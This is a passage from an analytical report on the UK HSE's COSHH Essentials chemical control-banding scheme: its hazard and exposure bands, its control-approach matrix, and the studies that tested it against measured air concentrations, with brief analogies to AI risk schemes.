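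A daily average is also a poor guide to the risk from substances that do their damage quickly. The French method therefore gives short tasks a reduction only when the most severe harm comes from repeated exposure, as with carcinogens. HSE's adjustment has no such condition. H331, "Toxic if inhaled", and H373, for organ damage from prolonged or repeated exposure, are both in hazard group C, so a ten-minute task gets the same reduction for either.

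HSE also gives a reason unrelated to toxicology, which is that ACTS judged strict controls less "reasonably practicable" for brief tasks than for prolonged ones. In British safety law, deciding what is reasonably practicable means weighing the cost and trouble of a precaution against the risk it removes. Full enclosure may cost as much for a job of a few minutes as for one that lasts all day, while preventing far less exposure.

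### One worker or thirty

The EP band estimates how intensely a task exposes the person who does it. Each band corresponds to a range of concentrations in the air, and the number of people who breathe that air does not affect the band. A workshop where one person uses 5 litres of solvent is in the same band as a workshop where thirty people each use 5 litres. If the thirty share a room, their vapours may mix and raise the concentration for everyone, but the band does not account for that either.

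Ignoring the number of workers makes sense for the scheme's purpose, because the target concentrations describe what is adequate for one person, and a worker who is alone needs as much protection as one who has colleagues. The French method similarly leaves out the number of workers, on the grounds that it is important in managing risk but does not change how severe the damage is.

A tool for nanoparticles, which are particles with at least two dimensions below 100 nanometres, does count workers. Paik, Zalk and Swuste (2008), in *Application of a pilot control banding tool for risk level assessment*, introduced the CB Nanotool, which they tried out at two US Department of Energy laboratories. Very little toxicological data on nanoparticles existed, and scientists had not agreed on whether to measure exposure by mass, surface area or number of particles. The tool gives each operation a severity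 score, from thirteen factors, and a probability score, from five. The probability score has a maximum of 100 points:

| Factor | Points | If unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of nanomaterial | 6.25 (up to 10 mg), 12.5 (11 to 100 mg), 25 (over 100 mg) | 18.75 |
| Dustiness or mistiness | 0 (none), 7.5 (low), 15 (medium), 30 (high) | 22.5 |
| Employees with similar exposure | 0 (1 to 5), 5 (6 to 10), 10 (11 to 15), 15 (over 15) | 11.25 |
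| Frequency | 0 (less than monthly), 5 (monthly), 10 (weekly), 15 (daily) | 11.25 |
| Duration | 0 (under 30 minutes), 5 (30 to 60 minutes), 10 (1 to 4 hours), 15 (over 4 hours) | 11.25 |

There are four probability bands, from "extremely unlikely" to "probable", and an operation moves up one band for every 25 points. The tool then combines the probability band with the severity band to choose from the same four kinds of control as COSHH Essentials. An operation that produces no dust or mist goes into the lowest probability band, whatever its other scores.

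An unknown factor gets 75% of the maximum points. Paik and colleagues considered the full score too conservative because it would burden laboratories unnecessarily. If all that is known about an operation is that it involves nanoparticles, it still needs containment. This is much stricter than COSHH Essentials, which puts untested substances in the mildest hazard group.

The number of employees can change the exposure band. A weekly operation that uses 50 mg of a moderately dusty nanomaterial for two hours scores 12.5 points for amount, 15 for dustiness, 10 for frequency and 10 for duration, for a total of 47.5. Having five employees adds no points, so exposure is "less likely". A sixth employee adds 5 points, which brings the total to 52.5 and makes exposure "likely". If the material has a high severity score, the required control then changes from a fume hood or local extraction to full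 containment, although the original five employees may still be breathing the same air.

The number of employees contributes at most 15 points, and each band is about 25 points wide, so it can never move an operation by more than one band. Dustiness can contribute up to 30 points, twice as many.

Paik and colleagues justify including the number of employees by saying that employees are more likely to be exposed when more of them do the activity. Adding employees raises the chance that at least one of them is exposed, but not each employee's own chance. If fifteen workers each independently have a 1% chance of a harmful exposure, the chance that at least one has one is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%, while each worker's chance is still 1%. The Nanotool's probability score combines the number of employees with factors such as dustiness, which do change the individual's chance, so it mixes group and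 individual risk. A count of an AI system's users would also measure the group, not how strongly the system affects any one person.

The developers tried the tool on five operations at the two laboratories. The existing controls matched its recommendation in three cases, exceeded it in one and fell short in one. Paik and colleagues take this as support for the tool, because experts had chosen the existing controls. But five operations are too few to show whether the points are right, and matching the experts' final choice of control does not show that counting employees improved the result. The point values were also set for small-scale research. The top class for amount starts at 100 mg, so a factory that handled kilograms would need different ranges.

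In *Managing Nanomaterials in the Workplace by Using the Control Banding Approach*, Ramos and Almeida (2023) explain that a later international specification for nanomaterials, ISO/TS 12901-2 of 2014, has four exposure bands. The band depends on the physical form and amount of the material, its potential to generate dust, and any exposure measurements, but not on the number of workers. Ramos and Almeida applied the specification at a Portuguese textile company where four workers handled a mosquito-repellent finish. Most tasks went into the second-lowest band, because the workers used more than a litre of the finish but it was a liquid suspension that was unlikely to form an aerosol.

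The number of workers is more useful for deciding which problem to fix first. If two workshops have the same concentration of solvent in the air and a safety adviser has time to visit only one, it makes sense to start with the one that has more workers. It is odd that the French method leaves this number out, because the method is designed to rank tasks by how urgently they need attention, not to prescribe a control for each task as COSHH Essentials does. Its reason for ignoring the number of workers is a good one for deciding how well to protect each person, but not for deciding whom to protect first.

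## How does the matrix turn two bands into a control approach?

Once an employer knows the hazard group and the exposure predictor band (EP band), they look up the control approach in a table. To build the table, HSE predicted the concentration of the substance in the air for each EP band under each kind of control, then chose the weakest control that would bring it down to the hazard group's target. The underlying idea, from HSE's *Principles of good control practice*, is that people who might breathe 100 times a benchmark concentration need much more effective controls than people who might breathe twice the benchmark.

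### The four control approaches

| Control approach | What the employer provides | Assumed reduction in exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CA1, general ventilation | A good standard of general ventilation and good working practices | None (the baseline) |
| CA2, engineering control | Local extraction, from a well-placed hood to a partial enclosure | 10-fold |
| CA3, containment | Full enclosure, with small leaks possible | 100-fold |
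| CA4, special | Whatever a specialist recommends | No figure |

HSE describes these reductions as precautionary in many cases, so good equipment may do better. The reductions are relative to CA1, a standard that a workplace can fail to meet. The general ventilation sheet in HSE's *Index to the Control Guidance Sheets* (1999) recommends 5 to 15 air changes an hour. In a workshop of 200 cubic metres, that means 1,000 to 3,000 cubic metres of fresh air an hour. Doors and windows are normally enough for a shop or an office, but a factory normally needs a fan. Where possible, the fresh air should pass the worker before it reaches the chemical. A closed basement has no such ventilation, so the CA1 predictions would underestimate the exposure of someone cleaning its floor with thinner.

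The guidance sheets for emptying sacks show how CA2 and CA3 differ. Both sheets cover kilogram quantities of a solid. Under CA2 (sheet 208), the worker handles the sack at a partly enclosed bench with an extractor. Air must flow into the enclosure at 1 metre per second or more, and see-through panels and plastic strips keep the opening small. The worker must be able to reach the disposal point for empty sacks without leaning into the enclosure head first.

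Under CA3 (sheet 304), the equipment includes a conveyor belt and an enclosed slitter that cuts the sacks open. Where the process allows, the firm keeps the equipment at a lower pressure than the room, so a leak draws air in instead of letting dust out. Before maintenance staff open the system, they need a written permit to work and must follow any special procedures, such as purging or washing.

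The minimum air speed at the openings is the same in both sheets, so the extra tenfold protection that HSE assumes for CA3 presumably comes from the fuller enclosure and from keeping the worker's hands and face away from the open sack.

Both sheets also cover cleaning, training and supervision. They call for a visual check every week and a full test of the extraction, generally at least every 14 months. HSE's 1999 booklet warns employers not to pick out individual pieces of advice, because they all work together to provide adequate control. A firm that buys the bench but never services the extractor can't count on the tenfold reduction.

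The boundary between CA2 and CA3 has some flexibility. HSE allows one CA2 design, a ventilated enclosure for tipping sacks or kegs into a mixer, for solids that need CA3, as long as the firm uses it only occasionally, about once a day. HSE's January 2026 lists still include both sack-emptying sheets, 208 in *Control approach 2* and 304 in *Control approach 3*.

CA4 also has sheets, which cover general principles, health surveillance for conditions such as occupational asthma, urine tests for isocyanates, and air sampling. They do not describe a stronger enclosure. At CA4, the scheme no longer specifies the equipment and leaves that choice to an expert. Many small firms have no such expert, and HSE's booklet includes the encouragement "Don't give up at this point!" for readers who get this result.

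### The predicted concentrations

The ACTS working party used professional judgement to predict the concentration for each EP band under CA1, CA2 and CA3. HSE publishes the results as ranges, in mg/m³ for solids and ppm for liquids:

| EP band | Solid, CA1 | Liquid, CA1 | Solid, CA2 | Liquid, CA2 | Solid, CA3 | Liquid, CA3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EP1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | below 5 | 0.001 to 0.01 | below 0.5 | below 0.001 | below 0.05 |
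| EP2 | 0.1 to 1 | 5 to 50 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.5 to 5 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| EP3 | 1 to 10 | 50 to 500 | 0.1 to 1 | 5 to 50 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.5 to 5 |
| EP4 | above 10 | above 500 | 1 to 10 | 5 to 500 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.5 to 5 |

For solids, moving up one EP band multiplies the concentration by ten, and moving up one control approach divides it by ten. The first three bands for liquids follow the same pattern.

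EP4 for liquids, which covers cubic metres of a highly volatile liquid, does not follow this pattern. If it did, CA2 would leave 50 to 500 ppm and CA3 would leave 5 to 50 ppm. HSE instead predicts 5 to 500 ppm under CA2, a range ten times wider than the others. Under CA3 it predicts 0.5 to 5 ppm, the same as for EP3, so containment has to reduce the concentration by more than the standard hundredfold. HSE's technical guide doesn't explain these differences, which affect two cells of the matrix.

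HSE refined the predictions by checking them against published exposure data or, where none existed, by peer review. In January 2017 it was still validating the predictions for containment.

### Choosing the first adequate control

For each task, HSE checks CA1, CA2 and CA3 in order and chooses the first whose predicted range is within or below the target range for the hazard group. If none is adequate, it chooses CA4.

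HSE illustrates this with a solid in hazard group B, which has a target of 0.1 to 1 mg/m³:

- **Grams of a low- or medium-dustiness solid (EP1).** General ventilation leaves 0.01 to 0.1 mg/m³, which is below the target range, so CA1 is enough.
- **Grams of a fine powder (EP2).** General ventilation leaves 0.1 to 1 mg/m³, which is exactly the target range, so CA1 is still enough.
- **Kilograms of a medium-dustiness solid (EP3).** General ventilation leaves 1 to 10 mg/m³, which is too high. Engineering control brings this down to 0.1 to 1 mg/m³, so the task needs CA2.
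- **Tonnes of a medium-dustiness solid (EP4).** General ventilation leaves more than 10 mg/m³ and engineering control leaves 1 to 10 mg/m³. Only containment reaches 0.1 to 1 mg/m³, so the task needs CA3.

The 1999 booklet has an example of the third kind. An imaginary printing firm buys a pigment called colbium in 20 kg kegs and weighs it into 2 kg bags. Colbium is harmful if inhaled, which puts it in group B, and it is a fine powder, so handling kilograms of it falls in EP3. Together, these bands mean the firm needs CA2. Its safety manager, Bev, rejects a less dusty form because only a fine powder will disperse properly in the ink. The workshop already has an enclosed weighing bench much like the one on the guidance sheet, but Bev suspects that the extractor is overdue for maintenance. If the extractor failed completely, the predicted concentration would return to 1 to 10 mg/m³, up to ten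 times the top of the target range.

Applying the method to every hazard group gives this matrix:

| Hazard group | EP1 | EP2 | EP3 | EP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | CA1 | CA1 | CA1* | CA2 |
| B | CA1 | CA1 | CA2 | CA3 for solids, CA2 for liquids |
| C | CA1 | CA2 | CA3 | CA4 for solids, CA3 for liquids |
| D | CA2 | CA3 | CA4 | CA4 |
| E | CA4 | CA4 | CA4 | CA4 |

*The exception that affects acetone: litres of a highly volatile liquid need CA2.

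Apart from that exception, solids and liquids differ only for groups B and C in EP4, where the irregular row applies. In EP4, a group C liquid has a predicted exposure under containment of 0.5 to 5 ppm, which matches the target, so it needs CA3. A group C solid needs CA4.

HSE's matrix gives CA2 for a group B liquid in EP4, which does not follow from HSE's rule. The predicted exposure under CA2 is 5 to 500 ppm, but the target range for group B ends at 50 ppm. Most of the predicted range is above the target, so a strict reading of "within or below" would rule out CA2 and give CA3. HSE may have chosen CA2 because the two ranges overlap. The table it published for employers gives CA3 instead.

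### A sum of logarithms

HSE does not write the matrix as a formula, but for solids in groups A to D, its figures reduce to a simple one. Let H be the number of the hazard group, from 1 for A to 4 for D, and let EP be the number of the exposure band. Then:

CA = H + EP − 3

Any result below 1 counts as 1, and any result above 4 counts as 4. For kilograms of colbium, H is 2 and EP is 3, so the result is 2 + 3 − 3 = 2, or CA2.

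The formula follows from the ranges. The top of the target range is 10 mg/m³ for group A and falls tenfold with each group, to 0.01 mg/m³ for D, so it equals 10^(2 − H). Under general ventilation, the top of the predicted range is 0.1 mg/m³ for EP1 and rises tenfold with each band, so it equals 10^(EP − 2). Each control approach above CA1 divides the prediction by another ten. Under a given control approach, the top of the predicted range is therefore:

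10^(EP − 2) ÷ 10^(CA − 1) = 10^(EP − CA − 1)

The control is adequate if this is no higher than the top of the target range:

10^(EP − CA − 1) ≤ 10^(2 − H)

Taking logarithms to base 10 removes the powers:

EP − CA − 1 ≤ 2 − H

Rearranging gives CA ≥ H + EP − 3. HSE chooses the weakest adequate control, so CA = H + EP − 3.

A result of 0 or −1 means even general ventilation does more than the task requires, but the scheme offers nothing weaker. A result of 4 means the task needs a thousandfold reduction in exposure compared with general ventilation, and a result of 5 means it needs a ten-thousandfold reduction. Containment provides only a hundredfold reduction, so both cases go to a specialist. The formula also has to treat EP4 as 10 to 100 mg/m³. HSE sets no upper limit for EP4, but this range fits the 1 to 10 mg/m³ that HSE predicts for EP4 under CA2.

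For liquids, the formula matches HSE's matrix except in the two cells that the irregular row affects. In EP4, it gives CA3 instead of HSE's CA2 for group B, and CA4 instead of CA3 for group C.

Because the bands add up, a firm can offset a higher hazard with a lower exposure. If a plant handles tonnes of a fine group C powder, changing to hard pellets lowers the required control from CA4 to CA2. Switching to a fine powder from group B would lower it only to CA3, and the plant would need one from group A, two hazard groups milder, to reach CA2. HSE says employers can use the scheme to compare substances when considering a substitute.

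Adding the numbers makes sense only because HSE defines hazard, exposure and control in terms of concentration. The hazard group sets a target concentration, the EP band gives a predicted concentration, and the control approach reduces the predicted concentration by a known factor. Each step in hazard group or EP band changes the corresponding concentration by a factor of ten, so a step up in one can offset a step down in the other.

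A grid can look convincing without this property. The CB Nanotool, for example, scores severity and probability in points, with no common unit to show that a step in one is equivalent to a step in the other. An AI scheme that counted users on one axis and graded dangerous abilities on the other would have the same problem. Its designers could still fill in the cells by judgement, but they would have to justify each one separately because they could not derive them as HSE did.

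### The table that employers see

Employers do not work with EP bands. The 1999 booklet goes straight from the amount and the dustiness or volatility to the control approach, and HSE's technical guide reproduces the same table:

| Hazard group and amount | Low dustiness or volatility | Medium volatility | Medium dustiness | High dustiness or volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, small | CA1 | CA1 | CA1 | CA1 |
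| A, medium | CA1 | CA1 | CA1 | CA2 |
| A, large | CA1 | CA1 | CA2 | CA2 |
| B, small | CA1 | CA1 | CA1 | CA1 |
| B, medium | CA1 | CA2 | CA2 | CA2 |
| B, large | CA1 | CA2 | CA3 | CA3 |
| C, small | CA1 | CA2 | CA1 | CA2 |
| C, medium | CA2 | CA3 | CA3 | CA3 |
| C, large | CA2 | CA4 | CA4 | CA4 |
| D, small | CA2 | CA3 | CA2 | CA3 |
| D, medium | CA3 | CA4 | CA4 | CA4 |
| D, large | CA3 | CA4 | CA4 | CA4 |
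| E, any amount | CA4 | CA4 | CA4 | CA4 |

The imaginary lacquer manufacturer in the booklet uses this table for citox. It uses a medium amount of citox, which is a medium-volatility liquid in group C, so it needs CA3. The firm decides to upgrade its system for getting citox out of the drums. It buys a drum pump suitable for flammable liquids, trains its staff to use it, and sets a date a month later to check that they are following the new procedures. Citox is flammable, so containment also reduces the risk of fire, although the scheme does not take fire into account.

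For most tasks, this table gives the same answer as the matrix. A cell-by-cell comparison turns up five exceptions, and in each one the published answer is one step stricter:

| Task | Derived matrix | Published table | Does HSE list the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litres of a high-volatility liquid in A | CA1 | CA2 | Yes |
| Cubic metres of a high-volatility liquid in B | CA2 | CA3 | Yes |
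| Cubic metres of a medium-volatility liquid in C | CA3 | CA4 | Yes |
| Cubic metres of a high-volatility liquid in C | CA3 | CA4 | No |
| Kilograms of a high-dustiness solid in A | CA1 | CA2 | No |

The 1999 booklet already lists CA2 for litres of a volatile group A liquid, so employers never got the weaker control approach from the published table. HSE calls the other two differences on its list precautionary, without further explanation.

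The layout of the table may explain three of the five. It has separate columns for medium dustiness and medium volatility, but only one for high dustiness and high volatility. Where a fine powder and a volatile liquid need different controls, a single cell cannot show both. Using the stricter control each time would give large amounts of volatile liquid in groups B and C the control level for powders, and kilograms of fine powder in group A the control level for liquids. HSE does not give this explanation, but it fits all three cells, including the two that HSE does not list.

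The two unlisted differences are unlikely to be printing errors, because HSE later redesigned the table as two wheels, one for solids and one for liquids, and these show the stricter control approach in both cells. The solids wheel also seems to show CA3 for grams of a medium-dustiness solid in group D, where the matrix and the published table both show CA2. HSE does not mention this difference, so it could be a mistake.

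One step can mean that a firm has to buy new equipment. Chalk dust, which the booklet gives as an example of high dustiness, would be in group A if its label had no health statements. Under the matrix, a workshop could handle kilograms of it with general ventilation, but the published table requires an engineering control such as local extraction.

The simple formula matches the published table more closely than the derived matrix does. Groups A to D have 72 combinations of hazard group, amount, and dustiness (for solids) or volatility (for liquids). The matrix agrees with the published table in 67 of them, and the formula agrees in 69 because it leaves out the irregular row for liquids in EP4.

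### Group E, where exposure drops out

The control approach depends on both bands for hazard groups A to D, but it is always control approach 4 (CA4) for group E, because HSE has no target concentration for those substances to compare a predicted exposure with. Employers using the 1999 booklet skip the questions about amount and dustiness if their substance is in group E, so a gram of pellets gets the same control approach as ten tonnes of fine powder.

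CA4 means something different for a substance that has a target. A firm using tonnes of a fine group C powder needs a specialist because containment would still leave 0.1 to 1 mg/m³, up to ten times the top of the target range. The firm knows how far containment would miss the target, and it could avoid CA4 by using less of the powder or buying it as pellets. Neither change would affect the result for a group E substance.

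The matrix does not use exposure when the hazard group is E, but HSE still takes account of it in a table for choosing respirators, which HSE regards as the last line of defence. Each respirator has an assigned protection factor, the number by which it should divide the concentration that the wearer breathes in. For group E, the table gives a factor of 10 for grams of a low-dustiness solid and 2,000 for tonnes of a fine powder, the same factors as for group D.

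Exposure also affects the result in HSE's separate table for weak mixtures of H334 substances, which can cause asthma. If nothing else in the mixture belongs to group C or D, the table gives CA1 for a small amount of a low-volatility liquid and CA3 for a large amount of a highly volatile one. When the concentration of the H334 ingredient reaches 0.5%, the ordinary rule for group E applies, so an increase from 0.4% to 0.5% would move a few millilitres of a low-volatility mixture from CA1 to CA4.

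### The answer for toluene

Toluene is in hazard group D and has medium volatility at room temperature. A task that uses millilitres of it is in EP2. HSE predicts exposures of 5 to 50 ppm under general ventilation, 0.5 to 5 ppm under engineering control, and 0.05 to 0.5 ppm under containment. The target is below 0.5 ppm, which only containment is predicted to meet, so the task needs CA3. HSE's containment sheets for work on this scale include one for a glove box. Toluene is also in group S, so the employer also needs the sheets on protecting the skin and eyes.

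A task that uses litres is in EP3. Even with containment, the predicted exposure is 0.5 to 5 ppm, up to ten times the target, so the task needs CA4.

These results depend heavily on two of toluene's hazard statements. The published table would give very different answers without them:

| Hazard statements counted | Group | Millilitres | Litres | Cubic metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | D | CA3 | CA4 | CA4 |
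| All except H361d (suspected harm to the unborn child) | C | CA2 | CA3 | CA4 |
| All except H361d and H373 (possible organ damage) | A | CA1 | CA1 | CA1 |

For litres of toluene, HSE predicts exposures of 5 to 50 ppm under engineering control, so a workshop with good local extraction would probably comply with the legal limit of 50 ppm. The matrix still requires a specialist because it uses the target for group D, which is at least a hundred times stricter than the limit. For millilitres, the same comparison suggests that general ventilation would meet the limit, but the matrix requires containment. If the work takes less than 15 minutes a day, the online tool lowers the requirement for millilitres to CA2, but litres still need a specialist.

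## How wrong can a banded answer be?

An employer can put every input in the right band and still leave workers badly protected, because the top of each band is ten times the bottom. For kilogram quantities of a medium-dustiness solid in hazard group B, the target range and the predicted range under engineering control (CA2) are both 0.1 to 1 mg/m³. Suppose the substance is safe only up to 0.15 mg/m³ and the workshop air contains 0.9 mg/m³. Both figures are within their ranges, but the workers are breathing six times the safe level.

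In the worst case, the safe level is just above 0.1 mg/m³ and the exposure is just below 1 mg/m³, so the workers breathe almost ten times too much. In the best case, they breathe about a tenth of the safe level. A rough calculation gives an idea of how common the bad outcomes could be. Suppose that the safe level and the exposure are each equally likely to fall anywhere in the range on a logarithmic scale, and that neither depends on the other. For any k from 1 to 10, the chance that the exposure is more than k times the safe level is then:

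(1 − log₁₀ k)² ÷ 2

With k = 1, half of such workshops would exceed the safe level for their substance. About 24% would exceed twice that level, and about 5% five times.

These odds apply only where the predicted range matches the target range. For solids, 13 combinations of hazard group and EP band in HSE's matrix lead to CA1, CA2 or CA3, and the two ranges match in eight of them. In another three, all in groups A and B, the predicted range is below the target range, so the exposure should not exceed the safe level. The last two are in group D, whose target range has no lower end, so the error for a very potent substance has no upper limit.

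The calculation also assumes that the safe level falls within the target range. Scheffers and colleagues found that exposure limits for dusts typically varied by a factor of 100 within a single hazard group, so some errors will be larger than tenfold.

### When the band itself is wrong

Because the band numbers are added together, an error of one band changes the answer for a solid in groups A to D by one control approach, unless the answer is already at the end of the scale. If the employer mistakes the group B solid's medium dustiness for low, kilogram quantities fall into EP2 and the matrix gives CA1. The air would then contain 1 to 10 mg/m³ of dust, which in the worst case is almost a hundred times the safe level.

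The same misjudgement is more serious when the quantity is in tonnes, because it lowers the exposure band from EP4 to EP2 and changes the recommended control from containment to general ventilation.

The hazard group can be wrong too, even if the employer copies the label correctly. Zalk and Nelson report that Rudén and Hansson compared the official European classification of 992 substances with data on how poisonous they are to rats when swallowed. The classification was too mild for 152 substances (15%) and too severe for 79 (8%). A substance labelled "harmful" that should be "toxic" goes into group B instead of C, unless another warning on its label already puts it in C or higher. The regulators may have had data that Rudén and Hansson lacked, but extra data should only have made the labels stricter, because the regulators' informal policy was to go by the most adverse result.

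HSE's adjustment for tasks under 15 minutes a day introduces a different error. HSE's *EH40/2005 Workplace exposure limits* (2024), the official list of British limits, gives a guideline that brief peaks should stay within three times the eight-hour limit for substances with no short-term limit. Since the adjustment can allow a concentration ten times higher, a short task could keep the daily average well within the eight-hour limit and still produce a peak more than three times the guideline.

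### Toluene's target and its legal limit

With toluene, the scheme errs in the opposite direction. It sets a target below 0.5 ppm because toluene is suspected of harming the unborn child, but the British legal limit is 50 ppm.

In *Evaluation of the COSHH Essentials Model with a Mixture of Organic Chemicals*, Lee, Slaven and colleagues (2011) illustrate this gap with two jobs at an American paint factory, making batches of paint and washing out the buckets. They took air samples from the workers over whole shifts. The typical (geometric mean) toluene exposure was 1.6 ppm for batch-making and 0.9 ppm for bucket-washing. Both exceed the scheme's target, but they are about 1/30 and 1/55 of the British limit.

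COSHH Essentials recommended a specialist for both jobs only because of toluene, which made up 0.6% of the solvent by weight in batch-making and 4.8% in bucket-washing. For the other four solvents, the strictest recommendation was engineering control. The factory already piped most of the raw materials into closed vessels and washed the buckets in enclosed machines, so the low readings do not show that general ventilation alone would have been enough.

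Experts set the same American guideline limit, 20 ppm, for styrene and toluene. But under the risk phrases then in force, styrene was in group B, with a target of 5 to 50 ppm, and the two solvents' targets were at least ten times apart.

The problem is that the label gives the kind of harm but not the dose at which it begins. The scheme's designers anticipated this, and their rules allowed a substance like toluene to move from group D to group C if good animal studies showed that the lowest dose harmful to offspring was above a set threshold. For inhalation, the threshold was 0.025 milligrams per litre, six hours a day. Lee and colleagues found published figures for toluene of 0.026 to 0.083 and tried to make the change in the online tool. The tool did not allow it, because toluene also had phrases for skin irritation and for damage from prolonged exposure. The change would have lowered the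 recommendation from specialist advice to containment.

Some of the hundredfold gap may not be the scheme's error. If Jones and Nicas are right that exposure limits partly reflect what industry can achieve, the 50 ppm limit may be too lax. But the American guideline of 20 ppm took possible pregnancy loss into account and is still 40 times the scheme's target.

A firm that uses toluene can at least discover this by sampling the air and comparing the result with the limit. Most chemicals have no limit, and HSE's *Workplace exposure limits* now puts the number that do at only about 500.

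### Three tests against measured air

In 2003, Tischer and colleagues at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health tested HSE's predicted concentrations against 958 measurements, 732 for liquids and 226 for solids. Most came from the institute's field studies over the previous decade, and some from the chemical industry. For over 95% of the institute's samples, workers wore the sampling equipment, usually for one to four hours during a particular task. The team used the old reports to work out which controls each workplace had, then compared each measurement with HSE's prediction for that EP band and control.

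Most of the measurements were within the predicted ranges, but the predictions were less accurate for two kinds of task. When workers used small quantities of fairly volatile liquids, such as varnishes and adhesives, under general ventilation, 5 to 22% of the samples were above the predicted range. When they handled powders with local extraction, 5 to 7% were above it.

The error with varnishes and adhesives comes from the bands. When a carpenter spreads a little varnish over a large tabletop, it evaporates from a large surface, but the EP band doesn't depend on surface area. The error with powders could come from the bands or from extractors that removed less dust than HSE assumes. Most of the data concerned medium amounts, with very little on millilitres or tonnes, so the test left much of the scheme unexamined.

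The results were far worse in the United States. In *Evaluation of COSHH Essentials for Vapor Degreasing and Bag Filling Operations*, Jones and Nicas (2006) used NIOSH reports written between 1981 and 2002. These covered 34 sites that cleaned parts in hot solvent vapour and 22 that filled bags with powders, with 708 air samples in all. For each substance, they worked out the scheme's recommendation and compared the samples with the top of the target range.

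Where a site had controls, 139 of 179 degreasing samples (78%) and 76 of 159 bag-filling samples (48%) were above the target. These figures look disastrous for the scheme until one compares the controls that the sites had with the ones it recommends:

| Operation | Scheme's recommendation | Control in place | Samples above the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degreasing | CA2 | Slot extraction | 30 of 38 |
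| Degreasing | CA4 | Slot extraction | 105 of 117 |
| Degreasing | CA4 | Containment | 4 of 24 |
| Bag filling | CA2 | Slot extraction | 1 of 2 |
| Bag filling | CA3 or CA4 | Slot extraction | 75 of 91 |

Slot extraction, a form of engineering control, draws air in through a narrow opening beside the work. In 180 of the 215 failures, the site relied on it for a substance for which the scheme would have recommended containment or specialist advice. Those failures are not evidence against the scheme and, if anything, support recommending stronger controls, as it does.

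That leaves 40 samples from tasks with the recommended type of control, of which 31 were too high. Jones and Nicas could confirm an adequate air speed at only 2 of the 13 degreasing sites known to have extraction. Investigators did not always check, so nobody knows how many of the other systems were faulty. The 31 high readings may be due to poor installation and maintenance, to HSE being too optimistic in assuming that extraction cuts exposure tenfold, or to both. Either way, workers were breathing too much solvent or dust, even though an employer who had chosen the type of equipment the scheme recommends would have thought the problem solved.

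Some of the failures also depend on Jones and Nicas's choice to compare average concentrations over the sampling period with targets that are eight-hour averages. They assumed that a degreaser was in use for ten minutes at a time, ten times a day. If a worker breathed 100 ppm during those 100 minutes and none for the rest of the day, the eight-hour average would be about 21 ppm. A sample taken only during the work would count as a failure for a group B solvent, although the eight-hour average is well below the 50 ppm ceiling.

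The failure rate depends even more on the choice of target. When Jones and Nicas used American legal limits instead, the rate fell to 9% for both operations. They warn against taking reassurance from this, because almost all the limits for the degreasing solvents were about 40 years old.

The same reports also contain overcautious errors, and these do come from the bands. Among degreasing samples from tanks without extraction, 102 of 167 (61%) already met the target, so a firm following the scheme would have bought equipment it did not need. Of these 102, 98 involved the milder solvents, for which the scheme recommends CA2. Degreasing tanks nearly always have cold coils that condense the vapour before it escapes, but the scheme rates the solvent by its boiling point and the temperature of the tank. Rating the solvent as low volatility to allow for the coils would have lowered the recommended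 control by one step. Bag filling has no such built-in protection, and only 3 of 36 samples taken without controls met the target.

*Review and Improvement of Chemical Hazard Risk Management* (Shin and Byeon, 2021) found over-caution on a much larger scale. It used official monitoring data from 2014 for 1,164 Korean workplaces, of which 708 handled solids and 456 handled liquids. COSHH Essentials gave CA4 for every one. Based on the measurements, 915 (79%) were at the lowest of four risk levels, where the average exposure is no more than 5% of the legal limit, and only 11 were at the highest.

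This tests the matrix less than it appears to. Shin and Byeon had data only for highly toxic substances under strict legal limits, and the H-statements put all of them in the top hazard group, where the amount and dustiness don't affect the answer. Shin and Byeon also used their own banding method with the hazard band taken from the legal limit. This put 49% of workplaces at the highest risk level, compared with 100% when they used H-statements, and the difference shows how much of the over-caution came from the labels. The remaining gap, from 49% to about 1%, comes mostly from replacing predicted exposures with measured ones.

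The exposure bands themselves matched the measurements poorly. HSE predicts a hundredfold rise in concentration from EP2 to EP4, but for solids the typical measurement rose only 1.4-fold. For liquids, the typical measurement in EP4 was about a tenth of that in EP3. One explanation is that the bands are poor predictors. Another is that plants handling tonnes of a toxic substance have better equipment than workshops handling a few kilograms, which would reduce the differences between bands. Shin and Byeon had no information on the controls and assumed general ventilation everywhere, so their data cannot show which explanation is right. They also rated every solid as highly dusty, which would raise the predictions.

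Banding also underestimated the risk in some workplaces. When the hazard band was based on the legal limit, measurement put 47 workplaces at a higher risk level than banding did, and all but one of them handled liquids.

### Can the matrix rank tasks backwards?

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox argues that grids of this general kind can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. He discusses matrices that cross probability with severity, where the size of a risk is probability multiplied by severity.

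Banding can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, with a cut at 0.5 between "low" and "high". A risk that is low on both rates as low, and one that is high on only one rates as medium. A hazard with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 therefore rates as medium, though its size (probability times severity) is only 0.065. A hazard with a probability of 0.38 and a severity of 0.37 rates as low, but its size is about 0.14, more than twice as large.

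If every hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.75, so that more severe hazards are less likely, every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low. Someone who used the matrix to set priorities would then do worse than by tossing a coin. Cox also objects that a single cell can contain risks of very different sizes.

HSE's matrix isn't immune. The comparable measure of risk is the concentration under general ventilation divided by the safe level. For solids that need CA2, this ratio can be anything from 1 to 100, and for those that need CA3 it can be anything from 10 to 1,000. The two ranges overlap between 10 and 100, where the order can be wrong:

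| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard group and EP band | B, EP3 | B, EP4 |
| Concentration under general ventilation | 9 mg/m³ | 12 mg/m³ |
| Safe level of the substance | 0.15 mg/m³ | 0.8 mg/m³ |
| Ratio | 60 | 15 |
| Control approach | CA2 | CA3 |
| Concentration after control | 0.9 mg/m³ | 0.12 mg/m³ |

The first task is four times as dangerous as the second but gets the weaker control. Its workers still breathe six times the safe level, while workers on the second task are well below their own safe level.

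Deriving the matrix from concentrations limits how wrong its answers can be. In groups A to C, if every input is in the right band and the safe level is within the target range, a reversal can happen only between neighbouring control approaches, and the two risks differ by less than a factor of ten. Group D has no such guarantee, because its safe levels have no lower limit. Nor does a matrix whose axes don't share a common unit.

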